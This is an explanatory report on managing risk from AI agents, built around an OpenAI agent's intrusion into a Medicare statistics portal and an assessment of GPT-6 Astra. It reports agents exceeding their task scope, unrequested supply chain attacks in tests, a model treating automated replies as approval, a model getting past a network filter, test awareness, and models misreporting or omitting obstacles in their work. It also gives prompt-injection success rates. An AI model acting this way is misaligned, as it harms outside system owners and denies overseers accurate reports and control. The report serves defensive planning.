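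The test file the Medicare agent created was another possible sign. Staff should know about every new file on a server that only publishes statistics, so a simple check for unexpected files would produce few false alarms.

Organisations need to keep website logs, as well as agents' transcripts, long enough to investigate a breach. On 18 September, 91 days after the breach, Services Australia was still searching its logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI had described. OpenAI's review is still running and may find older cases, so keeping logs for at least six months would be safer.

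### Leaving less for an agent to find

The agent read some of the portal's settings files, where developers often leave passwords. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but an organisation in this position should still replace every credential the agent could have reached. It should also store credentials separately, so that someone who can read the web server's files doesn't get them too.

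Services Australia's portal was separate from the agency's other systems, and Albanese said there was no evidence that the wider network had been compromised. That separation probably greatly limited the harm. The portal was a legacy system, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, has asked for its data to be moved to the government's main open data platform.

The Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) had urged organisations to deal with systems of this kind. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* lists replacing unsupported technology among their five priorities, along with patching faster and removing unnecessary connections.

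The July guidance also tells boards to accept brief outages of internet-facing services so that flaws can be repaired quickly. At Services Australia, executives first discussed how taking the portal offline would affect its users. If they had already agreed that a statistics site could go down for a few days, staff could have switched it off as soon as they read the email, then tested the flaw.

### Agreeing on notice and evidence

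Legal notice periods vary widely. Under Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, and may send the details in stages. OpenAI took 29 days, nearly ten times as long.

Australian privacy law looks more lenient, since it gives an organisation 30 days just to assess whether a suspected breach needs reporting. Services Australia has often been late itself. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time, according to a national audit cited in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

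Neither deadline seems to have applied to OpenAI's notice, because both laws protect personal information and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed any. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to report such incidents, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

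A customer can set a deadline by contract. The terms below would cover the problems that arose in the Medicare case.

| Subject | Possible term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Any unauthorised access to the customer's systems or data by the supplier's agents, including agents in training or tests | A clause on breaches of the supplier's own systems may not cover an agent that enters someone else's |
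| First notice | Within 24 hours of a credible sign, with whatever facts the supplier has | The customer can close the gap while the supplier investigates |
| Details | Within 72 hours, the times, source addresses, accounts used, and files read or changed | The customer can search its own logs |
| Evidence | The supplier keeps the transcript and network records until the customer agrees to their deletion, and lets an outside investigator read them | The customer need not rely on the supplier's summary |
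| Publicity | Each side tells the other before it makes an announcement | Neither learns of the incident from the news |

The last term reflects a concern that occupied Services Australia for some time. On 18 September an employee in Gallagher's office noticed that OpenAI planned to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Customers should be careful about asking for such a veto, because other organisations with the same flaw may need the warning.

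A small company that accepts a supplier's standard terms is unlikely to get all of this. A government department or a large bank has more bargaining power and could start with the first two terms, which place little burden on an honest supplier.

An organisation that has no contract with the supplier can't set terms, but it can make itself easy to warn. It should publish a security contact, have someone read the messages every day, including weekends, and send any report of an actual intrusion straight to staff on call. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", so it may have looked like the many routine tips such an inbox receives. Staff should also confirm any warning through a contact they find independently, because criminals could send fake ones. The report should then follow a fixed route to senior management, the regulator and any national cyber security body, so that staff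 on a weekend shift don't have to work out who else to tell.

### Ordinary security lapses or a new kind of failure

The companies present these incidents as unintended results of testing. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend", and Anthropic blames misconfigured evaluations. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. Kwon said a low double-digit percentage of OpenAI's computing power now goes towards alignment, which means making its models behave as people intend. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and expect later disclosures to be less severe.

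Critics see failures of ordinary security. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, quotes Jake Williams, an adviser there, who called OpenAI's failure to notice the agents' activity on its package server "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit pointed to missing controls that could have prevented the attack. Both were discussing the Hugging Face case, but Kwon's own remark that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" fits their argument, and also reflects badly on Services Australia's portal.

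These accounts overlap, because a misconfigured test is itself a security lapse. They differ more on whether better configuration will be enough. It should be for a hacking test that can run in isolation. But an agent that researches public spending needs the internet, and the Medicare portal was a legitimate place for it to look. Any allow-list long enough for the task would probably have included the portal. OpenAI would have had to notice during the run that the agent had gone from reading public pages to breaking into the server, which is what a trajectory monitor is meant to detect.

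The late notice is harder to defend. OpenAI knew about the breach by August, and no model limitation or other technical obstacle prevented it from sending an email.

### Who may be liable

The government said in September that a task force would consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence, since Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. The Australian Federal Police later told parliament that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That answer doesn't establish HeadTopics' claim that the agent broke no current law. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties.

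Intent is one difficulty, because criminal law often depends on what a person meant to do or knew, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to stop companies from escaping liability by arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the government's rapid review asked whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. One resulting recommendation is that officials consider a failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply if a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on the AI incident tracking site Bot Mutiny, notes that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have fallen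 under the proposed laws. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argues that the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable, because fines large enough to matter to such wealthy firms are almost impossible to impose.

The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It intends to introduce legislation in 2027. It has withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

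A parliamentary committee then recommended a compromise on compulsory reporting. According to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman's summary of the committee's final report, regulators could not use the information in a company's report to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. This would remove one reason for a company to stay silent, but it would make the victim's own logs more important, because they may be the best evidence a regulator can use. The recommendations do not change current law.

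None of this settles whether a victim could claim compensation. A customer's claim would depend partly on its contract, which may cap the supplier's liability. A victim with no contract with the supplier would have to rely on general law. If an agent has read only aggregate statistics, the main loss may be the cost of the investigation.

Piper Alderman advises that organisations using agents keep records of consequential actions. Those records could also help the owner of a website that an organisation's own research agent broke into, because the organisation would owe that owner the prompt and detailed notice that Services Australia did not get.

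## Assessing a model supplier: GPT-6 Astra as an example

Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI and no reason to study its models, but a company that wants to run an agent on one of them can study the evidence before signing a contract. GPT-6 Astra is a good example because both OpenAI and outside bodies have tested it, and some of the outside results conflict with OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI's own documents tell a customer

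Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber security. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's sandbox. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

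The rating covers what Astra can do, but not how often it would do it unasked. It is still useful for planning containment, because a sandbox with an unpatched flaw is a weaker barrier to Astra than to earlier models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, so ordinary customers don't get everything the rating covers.

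OpenAI's office tests are more relevant to most businesses. OpenAI had Astra work in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management applications. The instructions were vague and the permissions confusing, but each task had a safe solution. Astra caused a harmful outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then added a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting, and the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol.

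The policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but it made almost no difference to data leaks (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so a deployer should not expect 4.3% of its ordinary payments to go wrong. But the result shows that an instruction to ask first will not reliably stop a payment. OpenAI's users get the policy by default, but a deployer with its own harness should check whether it has to add the policy itself.

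OpenAI also reports a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks on a version of Astra with its safeguards on, so this test is closer to normal use than many of the others. On average, there was an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of injected instructions. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 hostile documents would follow the injected instructions in about two of them.

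Despite the general improvement, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials when OpenAI replayed its staff's Codex tasks. OpenAI's short safety overview omits this result and mentions only that serious flags fell by about half. PocketOS lost its database after an agent searched for a key, so a customer with live keys in its systems has good reason to read the full system card.

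### Where outside tests disagree with OpenAI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a task. It gave the model difficult security challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the results of every tool call, so Astra could not reach any real system.

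Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. A supply chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people use. Nobody had asked Astra to carry out such an attack, and the targets were outside the test's scope. Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

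OpenAI ran a somewhat similar test and got the opposite result. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and planted an easier route to an answer in systems outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

Neither test used the safeguards that normally block cyber attacks, so safeguards can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI penalises cheating during training, and what Astra learned from that may carry over better to a planted shortcut than to open-source software on the internet. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so a model that tries as often as its predecessor but is more skilful will get a higher score. Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its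 results. Until someone resolves the conflict, a customer should treat OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" as true only of the situations OpenAI tested.

AISI's 29.2% comes from hacking tasks run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block attack activity, switched off. It therefore doesn't predict how often an invoice agent would attack anyone. The classifiers are on for ordinary customers, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to stop this behaviour, but AISI's figure doesn't measure how often they succeed. These safeguards also offer little reassurance about many business errors, such as paying the wrong supplier, because those errors are not cyber attacks.

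AISI's results from changing the instructions are more useful to a deployer. In earlier results, which OpenAI published in the system card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below AISI's later 29.2%, perhaps because the test or the counting method changed. A sentence or two about scope is easy to add and seems to help a lot. The deployer also needs an egress control, since 0.4% would be four runs in every thousand.

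Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. AISI's system automatically told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A deployer whose harness sends such replies to keep unattended agents working should change the harness to refuse the request or wait for a person to answer.

In December AISI published a test of how well models could attack a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Astra took control of its target in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Sol failed every time. The models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models an easier start than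 AISI had intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading this as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But it also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Because the attack took a long time to run, a deployer can leave an agent much less opportunity for one like it by limiting how long the agent runs. An agent that needs ten minutes to process a claim, for example, has no reason to run overnight.

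### Who tested what

Customers can give more weight to a result if the supplier neither ran the test nor controlled its publication. Two more outside testers provide at least some evidence of this kind about Astra. Apollo Research looked for deception. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, reports on attacks against current software and hardware.

| Result for Astra | Who ran the test | Who published it | Main limit |
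|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on the planted shortcut | OpenAI | OpenAI | Only two planted services |
| Harmful outcomes in 3.0% of office tasks | OpenAI | OpenAI | Deliberately difficult tasks |
| 8.5% chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | OpenAI | A fixed collection of attacks |
| False data labels in 0.17% of runs | Apollo Research | OpenAI | Three days of testing |
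| Unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs | AISI | AISI | Simulation, cyber classifiers off |
| Control of a hardened network in every completed run | AISI | AISI | Safeguards off, no defenders |
| Large gains on most hacking challenges, none solved at the hardest level | Irregular | Irregular | Measures ability only |

Outside testers still depend on the supplier for access and time. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning, and the model expressed awareness of being tested in about 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Irregular thanks OpenAI in its report for the depth of testing it allowed, and a firm that needs such access has some reason to stay on good terms with the supplier.

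An organisation cannot use any of these figures to rank Astra against Anthropic's models. For example, Anthropic's 1.5% for attempted sandbox escapes by Claude Opus 5.5 and AISI's 29.2% measure different actions in different settings.

Both suppliers' models have also overstepped in AISI's own work. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply chain attack. OpenAI reports that Sol took two unsanctioned actions during AISI tests in which agents had live internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. Changing supplier would therefore not remove the risk. A company comparing two models should give both the same tasks from its own business, with the same permissions.

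### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

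The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's checks can stop a release, even when a delay helps its competitors. It doesn't show that the checks stop every release they should. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged the result itself. In its announcement, it didn't tell customers how far GPT-6.1 fell short or how narrowly the earlier Astra passed.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting to users, so some of that problem may remain.

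GPT-6.2 was also less resistant in some respects to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. A deployer can't assume that a newer version will be safer for its purposes. If staff rely on the agent's closing summary, the new version could be worse for them even if it is better at the task.

### Why a yearly questionnaire goes out of date

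Companies commonly assess their suppliers with an annual security questionnaire. A hypothetical Irish motor insurer might have received OpenAI's answers on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI changed Astra's system card on 9, 22 and 29 September, partly to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. The last change added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI then shelved one new version and released another before the end of November. The insurer's next questionnaire would not be due until September 2027.

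A model's name may not identify it precisely either. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A supplier that answers "we use GPT-5.6 Sol" has therefore not told the customer which version is running or whether last year's test results still apply.

The insurer may also have agents it never chose to buy. Suppose the vendor of its claims software stated in January that the product contained no AI. A June update adds an assistant that summarises claims, and an October update lets it send letters to customers. The vendor gets the model through a cloud company, which gets it from the developer. Claimants' data now passes through three companies, only one of which has a contract with the insurer. The insurer's purchasing department sees no new supplier, so nobody starts a review.

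A contract can deal with much of this by requiring the vendor to give notice before adding or changing an AI function, and to leave the function off until the customer turns it on. The notice should identify the exact model version, every company that handles the data, the actions the agent can take and how to disable it. The insurer should also check its software after major updates, because a vendor might not think a small new assistant is worth reporting. The yearly questionnaire is still adequate for facts that change slowly, such as who owns the supplier and where it stores data.

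### When a model changes or becomes unavailable

OpenAI's pause in September shows that a supplier may suddenly stop using a model. On 20 September, an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) ("OpenAI strengthens isolation of AIs after improper internet access") reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop did not work as expected.

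OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI now trains these models without internet access. Its own testing agents had found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave models limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more in OpenAI's internal system.

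The changes applied to research environments, which are separate from those customers use, so the pause probably did not interrupt customers' agents. But a supplier could also suspend a released model because of a flaw, and an insurer that uses the model to handle claims would then have to manage without it.

A supplier can also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to safety. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. This gave Cursor's customers about eleven weeks to prepare. Businesses that used an OpenAI model through Cursor depended on a contract between two other companies.

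The insurer can prepare for such changes in four ways. Suppose its agent handles 400 small claims a day.

**Version pinning** means asking for one exact version of a model instead of whichever version the supplier currently offers under the name. This prevents a new model from changing the agent's behaviour overnight. The supplier may still change the filters and monitors around the pinned version, and will eventually retire it. Pinning also delays improvements, such as Astra's better resistance to prompt injection. The insurer has to track retirement dates and set aside time to move to another version before each one.

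**Re-testing** means running the new version on old claims whose correct outcomes are known. The number of claims needed depends on how small a change the insurer wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new error rates, a common approximation for the number needed with each version is:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%, the insurer needs about 1,140 claims. If the new version disagrees with the recorded outcome in 5% of them, staff have 57 cases to examine. At 10 minutes each, this takes nine and a half hours, which is short enough to repeat for every change of version. A test on 50 claims would take less time but would probably miss the difference.

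**A second supplier** costs more. The insurer needs another contract and security review, and must adapt its instructions for the second model and run every test twice. It should also send that model some real work, perhaps 20 claims a day, because an untested backup may fail when it is needed. The backup will not help if the insurer gets both models through the same cloud company and that company has an outage.

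**An exit plan** sets out how the insurer would carry on without the agent. If a person takes 12 minutes per claim, 400 claims need 80 hours of work a day, or about 11 people. If the insurer kept only four trained staff, they could process 150 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 250 a day. After an 11-day outage, 2,750 customers would be waiting. The plan should state which claims come first and where to find temporary staff. The insurer also has to keep its instructions, test claims and records in a form that another supplier's model can use.

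For a low-risk agent that saves a few hours a week, pinning the model version and having a short exit plan are enough. A second supplier is worth its cost when the business could not cope with the backlog if the agent stopped working.

### What the law gives customers

Financial firms in the European Union have the strongest position. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since 17 January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have an exit plan.

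DORA puts most of this work on the customer, and an audit right is of limited use to a small insurer with nobody who can examine a language model. European supervisors can also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Customers can ask for the documentation, but the Act does not entitle them to a copy of each incident report.

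From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. Customers will be able to compare a supplier's conduct with its published plan, but here too they will need a contract to get prompt notice of an incident that affects them.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies also signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and external auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A customer that wants to rely on those audits should make sure its contract gives it the right to see the results.

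### An insurer's claims agent

The Irish insurer is now considering running an agent on GPT-6 Astra, in its own harness, to handle windscreen and minor damage claims, which average €600. The agent would read the claim form, photographs and garage estimate, check the policy and prepare a payment. The insurer's details and the supplier's private answers are invented, but the test results are the ones OpenAI and AISI published.

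The assessment begins with the organisation's exposure. Claimants and garages write the documents that the agent reads, so any of them could attempt a prompt injection. The files contain personal data, and some mention injuries. The agent would influence payments of about €240,000 a day. If it stopped, claims would build up at once.

The insurer decides that claims handling is an important function, so it applies DORA's stricter contract terms. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not settling motor claims.

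| Question | Evidence received | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Can a claimant's document redirect the agent? | Gray Swan's 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts | No test with the insurer's own documents |
| Will the agent pay without authority? | Unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of OpenAI's difficult office tests | Self-reported, and the insurer's harness may lack the confirmation policy |
| Can staff see why it acted? | The supplier offers summaries of the model's reasoning | AISI found up to 80% of summaries missing in long simulated runs |
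| Will the supplier report an alert about this agent? | OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra | The supplier promises notice but no deadline |
| How long will this version be available? | Six months' notice before retirement | No minimum notice of a suspension for safety reasons |

The insurer can close the first gap itself. It plants harmful instructions in copies of 300 old claims and runs the agent on them with no connection to the payment system. In two cases, the agent prepares a payment it shouldn't. Two failures in 300 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.4%, and a determined fraudster might succeed more often than the insurer's testers. The insurer concludes that it can't rely on the model to resist every injection, however good the published scores are.

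The insurer approves the agent for three months, for windscreen claims only. The agent has no email or internet access, and it doesn't receive files that mention injuries. The payment system pays automatically only if the amount is €300 or less and the garage is already on the insurer's list. After 40 such payments, it halts until a claims manager has reviewed them. The agent can therefore wrongly pay out at most €12,000 (40 × €300) before that review. A person approves all other payments.

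The insurer accepts the risk of a sudden suspension, because its staff can process windscreen claims by hand for a few weeks. It doesn't accept the lack of a deadline for alerts, so it makes the contract conditional on notice within 24 hours. If the supplier refuses, the insurer will keep the agent away from claimants' personal data or choose another model.

The approval also lists events that reopen the assessment before the three months end: a new model version, a new tool or permission, a security incident involving the supplier's agents, a retirement notice, and an error rate above 2% in a weekly sample of claims. For each event, a named person can switch the agent off without waiting for a committee.

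The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November is such an event. The insurer stays on its pinned version and reads what OpenAI has reported about the new one. Because the new model is more likely to omit known obstacles, the insurer adds 100 claims with a missing document to its usual re-test. The old version fails to mention the missing document in three cases and the new version in nine. The difference could be due to chance, but an inexpensive remedy works for both versions. The insurer programs its claims system to check for the required documents itself and refuse payment if one is missing, regardless of the agent's summary.
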